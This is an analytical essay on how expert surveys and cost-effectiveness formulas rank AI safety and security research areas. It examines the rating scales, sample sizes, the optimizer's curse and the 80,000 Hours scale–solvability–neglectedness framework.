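Emergence and scaling scores at least as high on both mean importance and mean tractability as every other area except CBRN evaluations, which has a higher mean tractability (4.33 versus 4.25). Any formula that increases with both means, whether or not it multiplies them, would therefore rank one of these two areas first.

However, even comparing means assumes that the answers are equally spaced as well as ordered. O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings for a few areas, and in some cases only one set of ratings fits both the mean and the variance. Oversight of agents must have received seven 5s, one 4 and one 3 for importance, which average 4.67. Multi-agent security, which protects groups of interacting AI systems, must have received four 5s and three 4s, which average 4.57. Oversight also has the higher mean for tractability, 4.22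 to 4.00, so it seems to be ahead on both measures.

Now suppose we code "neutral" as 2 instead of 3, and the two answers below it as 1.5 and 1. The order of the answers is unchanged, but oversight's mean importance drops to 4.56 while multi-agent security's stays at 4.57, so oversight no longer dominates. Oversight's lead depends on how far below "agree" we code "neutral", because one of its nine answers was "neutral".

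### Agreement is not size

Even a perfectly spaced agreement scale would measure how sure people are that a benefit is "significant", not how large they expect it to be. Suppose that solving one problem would certainly cut the risk of severe harm by 10 per cent, and that an expert considers this significant. The expert would strongly agree with the statement. Now suppose that solving a second problem has an even chance of cutting the risk by 60 per cent or doing nothing. Its expected benefit is three times as large, but the expert could hardly choose anything above "neutral", because the statement is as likely to be false as true.

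O'Brien and colleagues' summary describes importance as the "likelihood to significantly reduce AI harms", which fits this reading. But the abstract in the *Expert Survey* listing at ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls the result a ranking of "potential impact". A funder who reads the scores as measures of impact could easily choose a sure but modest gain over a gamble on a much larger one.

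There would be a case for multiplying the ratings if they were probabilities, because the product would be the chance that both statements are true, provided the two were independent. But "strongly disagree" would then need a value near zero, and the published coding gives it a fifth of the value of "strongly agree". Of the three codings above, 0 to 4 comes closest to meeting this requirement, and it moves access control down four places.

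The wording also hides differences among the most important areas. An area that would prevent one accident with 200 deaths and one that would prevent a global catastrophe can both earn a 5 for importance. The mean importance rating is 4 or higher for 40 of the 76 areas, and it is at the maximum for emergence and scaling.

*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, reports evidence that agree–disagree scales in general attract acquiescence, a tendency to agree whatever the statement, and that questions naming the quantity itself, such as "How good or bad is your health?", give better measurements. In *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) recommend the second kind of question for most purposes.

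Acquiescence is a particular problem for product scores. If it adds the same amount to every mean, it has the same effect as shifting the scale's zero point, so removing it could reverse rankings, as recoding did.

The survey might have asked directly how much of the risk a solution would remove, with answers from "almost none" to "most of it". Those answers would still only rank solutions, but they would rank them by benefit. Experts can also give numbers, as they did for MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, where they assessed 24 AI risks by assigning a probability to each of five levels of severity.

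### Different raters for different areas

Respondents rated only the categories they had chosen, so a high mean may reflect a promising area or generous raters. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes the simplest case of this problem, in which two reviewers each score one item. If the reviewers use the scale in arbitrarily different ways, as the paper allows, their raw scores are hard to compare.

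Some evidence suggests that groups of AI experts differ in this way. Schuett and colleagues found that staff of leading AI companies gave 50 proposed safety practices a mean agreement of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, while academics gave them 1.16. The groups did not differ significantly on any single practice, which suggests a small general difference in how readily people agreed.

A difference of that size matters when the two ratings are multiplied. At most seven people answered each question about multi-agent security, which came 8th with a score of 18.29. If they were half a point more generous on both questions than other raters, correcting for this would lower the score to 4.07 × 3.50 = 14.25, slightly below debate in 32nd place. O'Brien and colleagues note that every multi-agent area finished in the top 30 and take this as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent systems. But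 people who chose the multi-agent category rated several of its areas, so these high scores are not independent of one another.

The team recruited many respondents because they had written key papers in the areas the survey covered. It acknowledges that it could not check whether people favoured their own fields, because the survey was anonymous. Such bias would distort the ranking less if it were equally strong in every field than if it varied between fields.

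Averaging before multiplying also hides how individuals combined the two criteria. If one person rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another does the reverse, both means are 3 and the published method gives 9, although each person's own product is 5. For people who answered both questions, the average of their own products equals the product of the means plus the covariance of the two ratings. Opinions differed most on verifiable AI architectures, with variances of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability among 12 raters. The area's published score is 13.06, but the average of its raters' own products could be up to about 2.6 points higher or lower, depending on whether the people who thought it important also thought it tractable.

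### Small samples and the optimizer's curse

Four of the top five areas have at most four ratings per question, and the bottom three areas have three ratings per question. Of all 76 areas, 28 have at most four ratings per question. Mean importance ranges from 2.00 to 5.00 in those 28 areas, but only from 2.90 to 4.38 in the 13 areas with at least ten ratings on both questions. The first range is wider partly because it covers more areas, but small samples also produce extreme averages by chance.

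One answer can have a large effect when an area has few raters. If one of the three people who gave emergence and scaling a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. Detecting hidden capabilities in models, which came sixth, had 16 raters, and one lower importance rating would have moved it down only one place.

Health researchers have measured how many raters a stable ranking needs. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, drew random samples from a panel of 91 experts who had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. With 15 experts, a typical sample's top 20 shared 12 ideas with the full panel's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. With 55 experts it shared 15, and larger samples improved little on that. The experts mostly answered yes, no or not sure on five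 criteria, so the figures don't carry over exactly to a five-point scale with two criteria. But only three areas in the AI survey had at least 15 raters on both questions, and most had fewer than eight.

Small samples also tend to make the top-ranked option's estimate too high, even if no rater is biased. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose each option's estimate is right on average, and someone picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals the best true value. The chosen option's true value can't exceed the best true value, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value, and higher when there is real uncertainty about which option is best.

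Smith and Winkler (2007) give the size of the effect for three options with equally noisy estimates in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the true values are equal, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. If neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73 per cent of the time. At three standard errors apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option ranks first 98 per cent of the time. The excess also grows with the number of options, and would be about 2.4 standard errors with 76 equally good ones.

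*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that picking the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. When all the estimates are equally noisy, that option is still the best bet, and the mistake is to believe its score. This reasoning fails when some estimates are much noisier than others, as in a survey with three raters for one area and 16 for another.

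The blogger titotal simulated this for 30 charitable programmes in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The programmes' true effects all came from one distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the programmes and 200 for the other half. A noisily measured programme had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the best of the well-measured programmes instead saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

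Smith and Winkler's remedy, which titotal applies, is to pull each estimate V towards a prior guess μ:

corrected value = αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1/(1 + (σ_error/σ_true)²).

Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the estimation errors and σ_true is that of the true values. In the simulation, α was 0.8 for the well-measured programmes and 0.2 for the noisy ones. After this correction, the candidate with the highest score was usually the better of the two leading candidates.

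The main obstacle, as titotal says, is that nobody observes the two standard deviations directly, but the survey allows a rough guess. It assumes that individual ratings of each area have a variance of 1, which lies between the published extremes of 0.20 and 2.97. Given how many people rated each area, chance would then produce a variance of about 0.19 among the 76 means on each question. The actual variance is 0.43 for importance and 0.24 for tractability, which leaves about 0.25 and 0.05 for real differences between areas. On this assumption, most of the apparent variation in tractability is noise.

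If we use the overall averages, 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability, as the prior guesses, the leading areas change as follows:

| Area | Ratings (importance, tractability) | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 16.5 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 16.4 |
| Emergence and scaling | 3, 4 | 21.25 | 15.8 |
| Evaluating deception | 4, 4 | 20.19 | 15.6 |
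| CBRN evaluations | 3, 3 | 20.22 | 15.2 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4, 4 | 19.13 | 15.2 |

After the correction, oversight of agents and the detection of hidden capabilities rank first and second among all 76 areas, because more people rated them. The correction keeps the 1–5 coding, so the zero is still arbitrary. It also treats errors as independent, although areas in the same category share raters, and titotal notes that correlated errors make the curse weaker. The corrected ranking is therefore no more final than the published one, but it shows that first place depends on how much we trust three or four people's ratings.

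### Reading the list in bands

O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that 53 respondents are too few to represent the field, and that the many machine-learning academics surveyed may have favoured topics popular in their own field. They also say that a test of $10 million over two years counts against slow or expensive research, so they separately list the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability. Access control leads that list, and the team suggests that governments could fund such work on a larger scale.

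The variances support their caution. Oversight of agents is one of the five areas on which raters agreed most, but its score of 19.70 has a standard error of about 1.4 if errors on the two questions are independent. Raising or lowering the score by one standard error would place the area anywhere from second to eighth. For verifiable AI architectures, the same calculation gives a range from 24th to 61st.

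Larger panels have the same difficulty at the top of their lists. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) had 42 experts score 163 research ideas and calculated a 95 per cent interval for each overall score. The first idea scored 0.860, with an interval from 0.805 to 0.900, so the data don't separate it from the seventh, which scored 0.808. The lowest-ranked idea scored 0.317, with an interval that ended at 0.387, so the top of the list is clearly separate from the bottom.

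The AI survey's areas can also be selected without multiplication, by keeping only those with a mean of at least 4, or "agree", on both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues say they limited their list of the 15 most promising areas this way, but the printed list is the 15 areas with the highest products. Its 11th entry, safety in multi-agent interactions, has a tractability of 3.86, and its 12th, mechanisms of reasoning, has 3.50. Exactly 15 areas do pass the filter, but in place of those two entries they include the areas ranked 16th and 19th, on communication between AI agents and on aligning AI with plural values.

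Applied as stated, the filter divides the 76 areas into three bands. Fifteen pass on both importance and tractability, 27 pass on one, and 34 pass on neither. Every area in the top band has higher published means on both questions than every area in the bottom band, so any formula that rises with both means will rank the top band above the bottom one. The bands stay the same whether the scale starts at 0 or 1, as long as the cutoff moves with it. In the middle band, 25 of the 27 areas pass on importance and fail on tractability, which a funder couldn't see from the product of the two scores. Some of those areas might pass on tractability with a bigger budget.

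An area's band can depend on very few ratings. Six of the fifteen areas in the top band have a mean of exactly 4.00 on at least one question, so a single rating one point lower would push any of them out. The bottom band includes all four areas of deep-learning theory, each with three ratings per question. The same three people could have given all of those ratings, in which case the whole field's low placement rests on their opinion.

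## A 2026 security agenda that gave its ratings numerical sizes

The 2025 survey's ratings recorded how strongly experts agreed that an area mattered, not how much working on it would help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to give each rating a numerical size. Their agenda, led by people from the AI security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, ranks 68 projects for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse.

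The team drew up a first list of about 60 ideas after five interviews. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. They could skip projects. Seven other experts then rated how much effort each project would take, counting difficulty and coordination as well as money. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts that were large enough to make substantial progress. The team combined the results as follows:

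cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The team recoded the importance ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. One project rated 5 is therefore worth ten rated 4 or a hundred rated 3, while a 2 means no value and a 1 means harm. If those sizes are right, the importance scale has a real zero, which the survey's scale lacked, so dividing importance by effort makes sense.

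### What the recoding does to the averages

Suppose ten people rate two projects. The first gets five 5s and five 3s, and the second gets two 5s and eight 4s. On the original scale the second project has the higher mean, 4.2 to 4.0, but after the recoding the first does, 50.5 to 28. A recoded mean is close to the percentage of raters who gave a 5, because the other ratings together add at most 10 points.

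The same thing happened in the real ranking. Gekker and colleagues did not publish individual ratings, but they gave the mean and standard deviation of the recoded ratings for 20 projects. For the four below, only one set of ratings from a panel of up to 14 people fits both figures:

| Project | Number of 5s, 4s, 3s, 2s, 1s | Mean, 1 to 5 | Recoded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
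| Sharing intelligence on threats with AI labs | 5, 6, 1, 0, 0 | 4.33 | 46.75 |
| Confidential computing | 4, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 |
| AI security resource hub | 1, 1, 5, 4, 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 |

The deterrence strategy, which would set out how the US government would respond if another country stole or sabotaged AI systems, ranked first for importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth, although all eleven of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5. On the original scale, confidential computing ranks above the deterrence strategy, which would be seventh at best.

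Which of these two projects ranks higher depends on how much a 5 is worth. If a 5 counts as x and the other codes stay the same, the deterrence strategy scores (4x + 22)/9 and confidential computing scores (4x + 70)/11. The deterrence strategy scores higher when x is above 48.5. Confidential computing therefore ranks higher if a 5 is worth four times as much as a 4, and the deterrence strategy ranks higher if a 5 is worth five times as much. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) develops a general version of this test for survey research. The test finds the least uneven recoding that would reverse a result. A result deserves more trust if only a very uneven recoding can reverse it.

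The resource hub, a public collection of security guidance and tools, ranked first of all 68 projects for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, but that rank depended on one person's rating. Its twelve importance ratings add up to 105 points after recoding, and 100 of those points come from a single 5. If that person had given it a 4, the total would have been 15, the cost-effectiveness score would have been 0.33, and the hub would have ranked eleventh at best. On the original scale, the same change would have lowered its mean importance rating only from 2.75 to 2.67.

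Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the recoding may amplify extreme ratings. They also note that the step from 4 to 5 covers 82 per cent of the new scale, so a panel that mostly agrees can have a very large standard deviation. They therefore measured disagreement on the original scale and showed it with shades of colour.

The negative code causes a different problem. Dividing a negative number by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so needing more effort or being in a crowded field raises a harmful project's score. Suppose two projects both have a mean importance of −4 and nobody is working on either. If one takes 2 units of effort and the other takes 8, their scores are −2 and −0.5, so the second ranks higher even though it takes four times as much effort to do the same harm. None of the 20 projects with published scores has a negative mean, so this did not affect the top of the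 list, but it would distort the order of any harmful projects at the bottom.

### Which factor decides the order

When a formula multiplies and divides, the factor with the largest proportional differences has the most influence on the ranking. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the denominator, which is effort times one more than the number of existing efforts:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied denominator |
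|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Risk management for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

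(Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Confidential computing has nearly five times the importance of the resource hub, but its denominator is between 450 and 750 times as large. The range is wide because the published score of 0.02 is rounded.

Confidential computing's cost-effectiveness would have been below 0.06 even if every rater had given it a 5. Nine of the 20 projects are on the published list only because of their importance, and none of the nine could have reached the top eleven for cost-effectiveness even with unanimous 5s. Importance would have mattered even less without the recoding, because the 20 projects' mean ratings on the original scale differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

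Ranking the listed projects by the denominator alone puts more than nine in ten pairs in the same order as the full formula. The more important project has the higher cost-effectiveness score in fewer than three in ten pairs. This second figure is a misleading guide to all 68 projects because the list contains only the top ten for importance and the top eleven for cost-effectiveness, with one project in both groups. Leaving out projects with middling scores on both measures can make the measures look opposed even when they are unrelated.

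Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* observes that the most cost-effective projects are basic shared tools, while many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out. This pattern partly results from the method, because the formula divides by effort and the list leaves out the projects in between.

Effort probably accounts for most of the difference between denominators. Gekker and colleagues report that the number of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. They mention a rubric for rating effort but do not print its scale. The scale was probably much wider than 1 to 5, because otherwise confidential computing would need at least 340 existing efforts to reach its denominator, and the counts would have had a large influence. The ranking therefore probably depends heavily on seven people's answers about effort and the numbers used to code them.

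A milder effort scale would change the top of the list. If we take the square root of each denominator, which halves its proportional influence, auditing protocols come first and the resource hub falls to fourth. The projects without published scores would rank below the hub, because their importance is at most 33.14 and their cost-effectiveness at most 0.48.

Publishing the effort scores would also help readers judge a conflict of interest that the agenda discloses. Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing, and projects on these subjects ranked third and second for cost-effectiveness. Outside experts supplied the ratings, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for features of the method that might favour the authors' companies. But the choice of effort scale can change these projects' rankings considerably, so the reasons for that choice matter too.

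### What the "+1" assumes

The "+1" stands for the new project a funder might support. Gekker and colleagues assume that all efforts on a problem, including the new one, contribute equally. With four existing efforts, the new one gets credit for a fifth of the value.

A project's equal share of the credit is not the same as the difference it makes. Suppose four groups will together produce 100 units of value, or 25 each. If a fifth group joins and the total stays at 100, the new group gets credit for 20 units even though it has added nothing.

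The formula measures added value correctly if the total grows with each new effort in a particular way. The first effort must add 1 unit, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. This is a reasonable pattern of diminishing returns, but there are others. The next table shows how much one more effort adds, as a fraction of what the first effort would add:

| Assumption | No existing efforts | 1 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
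|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda's formula | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total progress grows with the square root of the number of efforts | 1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Each effort has an independent 10% chance of solving the whole problem | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Each effort has an independent 50% chance of solving the whole problem | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

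In the last two rows, a new effort matters only if all the existing ones fail. If nine existing efforts each have a 10 per cent chance of success, all nine will fail 39 per cent of the time, so a tenth is still well worth having. If each has a 50 per cent chance, at least one of the nine will almost certainly succeed.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose two projects each have an importance of 30. One needs 3 units of effort and has nine existing efforts, and the other needs 12 units and has one. The agenda's formula scores them 1.0 and 1.25, so the less crowded project ranks higher. The crowded project ranks higher under the square-root assumption, with scores of 1.6 and 1.0, and also if each effort has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, with scores of 3.9 and 2.3. If that chance is 50 per cent, the less crowded project ranks far higher.

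How much a second effort adds depends on the project. A second taxonomy of AI security terms might add little to the first, or even cause confusion, but a second team trying to build tamper-proof hardware would be useful if the first was likely to fail. A count of efforts also treats a small team and a large government programme as equal if both pass the minimum size. Secret work doesn't appear in the count, although the researchers made informal inquiries to find some of it.

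### When categories may become numbers

The recoding of importance raises a general question about the spacing between scores, which search engine researchers have debated in detail. One of their common measures gives a page of search results a score of 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, with 0 for a page that has no relevant results. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argued that researchers should not average such scores, because their possible values are unevenly spaced and so do not form an interval scale. They proposed replacing them with evenly spaced scores in the same order.

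Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that anyone may turn categories into numbers if there is an outside reason for each number. His main example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are only an order, so an "average professor" makes no sense, but the university can average the salaries even though the steps between them are unequal. If search users value a relevant first result twice as much as a relevant second one, averaging scores based on those values is just as legitimate.

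Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answered that the relations between numbers must match relations between the things measured, so knowing where the numbers came from is not enough. For an interval scale, they take this to require equal steps. They applied this to the salaries too, and concluded that mean salaries "cannot be computed". Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, found this absurd. He argued that, on their view, the university could not average its salaries if $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 were the only possible amounts, but presumably could if small bonuses filled in the missing $50 steps.

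Moffat is right about the salaries. A dollar is worth the same at every rank, and the university's total bill doesn't depend on which salaries it chooses not to offer. But his opponents are right that having a good reason to choose certain numbers doesn't by itself show that their ratios match anything. Salaries can be checked against actual money. Moffat also accepts that averages mean little if people are free to choose the numbers, and he defends averaging referees' scores for conference papers only if the organisers fix the numbers on principled grounds before looking at the results.

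By this standard, the agenda's recoding is better founded than coding the answers from 1 to 5 out of habit, but less well founded than the salaries. Gekker and colleagues say they took the sizes directly from the wording of the guide that raters used. If the guide described each level as ten times as valuable as the one below, a rater who chose 5 meant something like 100, and a plain average would have misrepresented that judgment. If the guide used only phrases such as "very important", the factor of ten came from the researchers. The agenda doesn't reproduce the guide or say when the team chose the numbers.

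A funder could test the sizes by asking raters how many projects rated 4 they would accept in exchange for one rated 5. If a 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4, they should refuse nine and accept eleven. Someone who would refuse even twenty thinks a 5 is worth more than ten times as much as a 4. The answers would also show whether different raters have the same sizes in mind, which the recoding assumes when it averages their ratings.

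### Levels defined in deaths and dollars

Another way to give ratings a size is to define each level by something countable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this in the MIT study of 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

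| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | none | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Spreading points across rating levels lets experts express uncertainty that a single rating hides. Suppose a rater for the security agenda thought a project was equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 2. Its expected value on the recoded scale would be 50, but the nearest available ratings were worth 10 and 100. The rater could have recorded this uncertainty exactly by putting 50 points on 5 and 50 on 2.

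The study also reports a mean severity for each risk, using the level numbers from 1 to 5. This treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean of 3.49, but the experts gave them different chances of causing a catastrophe, 21.5 and 16.6 per cent. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the expected losses from catastrophes alone would be $215 billion and $166 billion. Severe harm could not close this $49 billion gap, because that level stops at $10 billion. The uncertainty intervals for the two probabilities overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the mean severity would not show it even if it were.

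The levels are not fully consistent in how they equate deaths with money. Level 3 runs from one death or $1 million to 99 deaths or $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The top of level 4 equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death, and level 5 starts at about $100,000 per death. The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that their experts know about AI risks but may not be well-calibrated forecasters.

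The study has no ratings of how tractable each risk is, so it can't rank research by cost-effectiveness. But the experts also gave a second set of probabilities, assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, and the chance from AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by about 8 points, to 9 per cent. The survey was deliberately vague about these efforts and gave no costs, so each expert had to imagine what they would be. If the same pair of questions specified a programme and a budget, the answers would measure how much risk the money removed, without a separate rating for tractability.

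## A product that follows from its definitions

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines its criteria so that their units cancel when multiplied. This gives a reason for multiplying them, which rating forms usually lack. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further with researchers at Oxford.

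The framework starts from what a donor or job-seeker wants to know, which is how much good one more dollar or one more person would do. It splits this into three ratios:

scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources

neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or person)

Scale is a form of importance, and solvability is a form of tractability. When we multiply scale, solvability and neglectedness, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

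The definitions also determine the exponents. If we squared solvability, the units would no longer cancel, and the result would not measure anything a donor wants. Each ratio has a true zero, so the product passes the test for ratio scales.

This argument covers only the quantitative version of the framework. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, written for a wider audience, asks about the same three criteria without attaching numbers. Before 2017 the organisation scored solvability qualitatively. 80,000 Hours then redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. If an area receives R dollars a year, one extra dollar is 1/R of a doubling, so

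good done per extra dollar = G × s ÷ R,

where G is the good that would come from solving the whole problem and s is the share that a doubling would solve.

### Is neglectedness a separate factor?

*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* objects that the proportional increase in resources is an artificial quantity, since a funder cares about dollars. It instead combines solvability and neglectedness into one ratio, the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. Existing spending then indicates only how far diminishing returns have set in.

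The two versions agree whenever the estimates are consistent, because s ÷ R is the share solved per dollar. The longer version is worth using only if its parts are easier to estimate, and 80,000 Hours says this is why it splits the quantity up. A funder can often look up existing spending, at least.

Low spending can make the less tractable of two equally important areas the better buy, although the same post argues that it never can. Suppose the next $1 million would solve 10/R per cent of one area and 5/R per cent of another, where R is each area's existing spending in millions. The first area is more tractable, because at equal spending the money solves twice as much of it. But if the first already has $100 million and the second has $10 million, the next million solves 0.1 per cent of the first and 0.5 per cent of the second.

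An area with no funding causes a different problem, because there is nothing to double. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. For obscure research areas, that assumption can determine the score. If the true figure is $100,000, the area is ten times as neglected as its score implies.

80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems, such as malaria, tend to look better than broad ones, such as global health. This happens because people pick out the promising parts of a broad problem. The formula itself doesn't favour small areas. If we cut an area into two identical halves, each has half the scale and half the spending, so G × s ÷ R stays the same. With ratings from 1 to 5, the score can change, since halving an area might lower its importance by a point and leave its neglectedness unchanged. The formula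 gives a wrong score if someone enters the scale of the whole area but the spending on only one part of it.

### Adding logarithms

The ratios vary widely between problems. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. The framework therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users add the scores instead of multiplying them.

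The next table applies the published scoring guide to two alignment areas, using invented numbers:

| | Evaluation methods | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk if solved | 0.1 percentage points (score 12) | 1 percentage point (score 14) |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% (score 6) | 1% (score 4) |
| Annual spending | $10 million (score 8) | $100 million (score 6) |
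| Total score | 26 | 24 |
| Fall in risk per extra $1 million | 0.001 points | 0.0001 points |

Whether you multiply the quantities or add the scores, the next million does ten times as much good in evaluation methods. 80,000 Hours would still treat this as a close call, because it is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their totals differ by at least 4 points, which is a factor of 100. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, but it doesn't believe the real gaps are that large. A very high score may come from a mistake, and work that looks unpromising can turn out to be useful.

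A reader can check an estimate of solvability by working out the spending it implies. For interpretability, if each doubling of spending solves 1 per cent of the problem, solving 10 per cent takes about ten doublings, which would raise annual spending from $100 million to $102 billion. A reader who finds that too pessimistic might enter 10 per cent per doubling instead, and both areas would then score 26.

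Multiplying these scores instead can reverse a ranking. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* compares a problem that scores 0, 0 and 12 for scale, solvability and neglectedness with one that scores 4, 4 and 2. The sums are 12 and 10, but the products are 0 and 32. The post presents the first problem's higher sum as a point on which its own version of the framework differs, since neglectedness outweighs both other factors. The quantities behind the scores support the sum's ranking, because the first problem yields one year of healthy life per $10 million and the second yields one per $100 million.

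### When progress comes all at once

Some alignment agendas may produce nothing useful until they succeed. For example, half a proof that a certain kind of AI system is safe may protect nobody. For such agendas, it is unclear what "10 per cent of the problem solved" could mean.

80,000 Hours uses expected values, so a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Solvability is then the probability that doubling the resources solves the problem.

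*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models such a problem with a threshold D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves everything. Nobody knows D in advance, so the expected return rises smoothly even though the actual return will jump. For someone who knows almost nothing about the difficulty, the essay recommends a power law. After R dollars of work without success, the chance that the problem needs more than x dollars in total is

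P(D > x) = (R/x)^α, for x ≥ R and some positive α.

The chance that a doubling succeeds is then 1 − 2^(−α), whatever R is. With α = 0.15, it is about 10 per cent. The chance that the next dollar succeeds is about α/R, so its expected value is G × α/R, which has the same form as the framework's product.

The framework can therefore handle an all-or-nothing agenda, but R in this model is all the money ever spent, while 80,000 Hours counts annual spending. By the annual measure, an agenda that has received $10 million for one year gets the same neglectedness score as one that has received $10 million a year for twenty years. The second is still unsolved after twenty times as much work, which suggests it is harder.

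The smooth pattern also depends on not knowing how much work a problem needs. Suppose researchers know that a proof will take between $90 million and $110 million of work, with every amount in that range equally likely, and they have spent $50 million. Doubling their spending to $100 million gives a 50 per cent chance of success, an average of 1 percentage point per million added. But a single $10 million grant made now has no chance of finishing the proof, while the same grant made after $90 million of work has a 50 per cent chance. The average is a good guide for a funder who will pay for the whole doubling, but not for one with a single grant to give.

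Counting finished sub-questions can also mismeasure the share solved. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* notes that a single sub-question may contain almost all of the difficulty. If an agenda has ten sub-questions and one of them needs 90 per cent of the work, a team that has answered the other nine has done only a tenth of the work.

### Whether returns diminish smoothly

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the three ratios multiply to the marginal impact by definition, whatever the pattern of returns. Predictions need a further assumption, usually that scale and solvability stay the same as spending grows. Each doubling of spending then solves the same share s of the problem, so total progress grows with the logarithm of spending.

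Under this assumption, the first dollar of a doubling does about 1.44 times as much as the average dollar. That doesn't affect a ranking if the same factor applies to every area. If returns follow different patterns in different areas, the factor will vary and the ranking may be wrong.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why logarithmic returns might be common in research fields. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, with about as many costing $1 million to $10 million as costing $10 million to $100 million, and so on, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will spend about ten times as much on each cost range as on the one before, for about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern when researchers always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

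The approximation is worse when researchers work on every problem at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of extra work. In the simulation, that value falls only by a factor of 1.4, because few problems remain and each gets more attention. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

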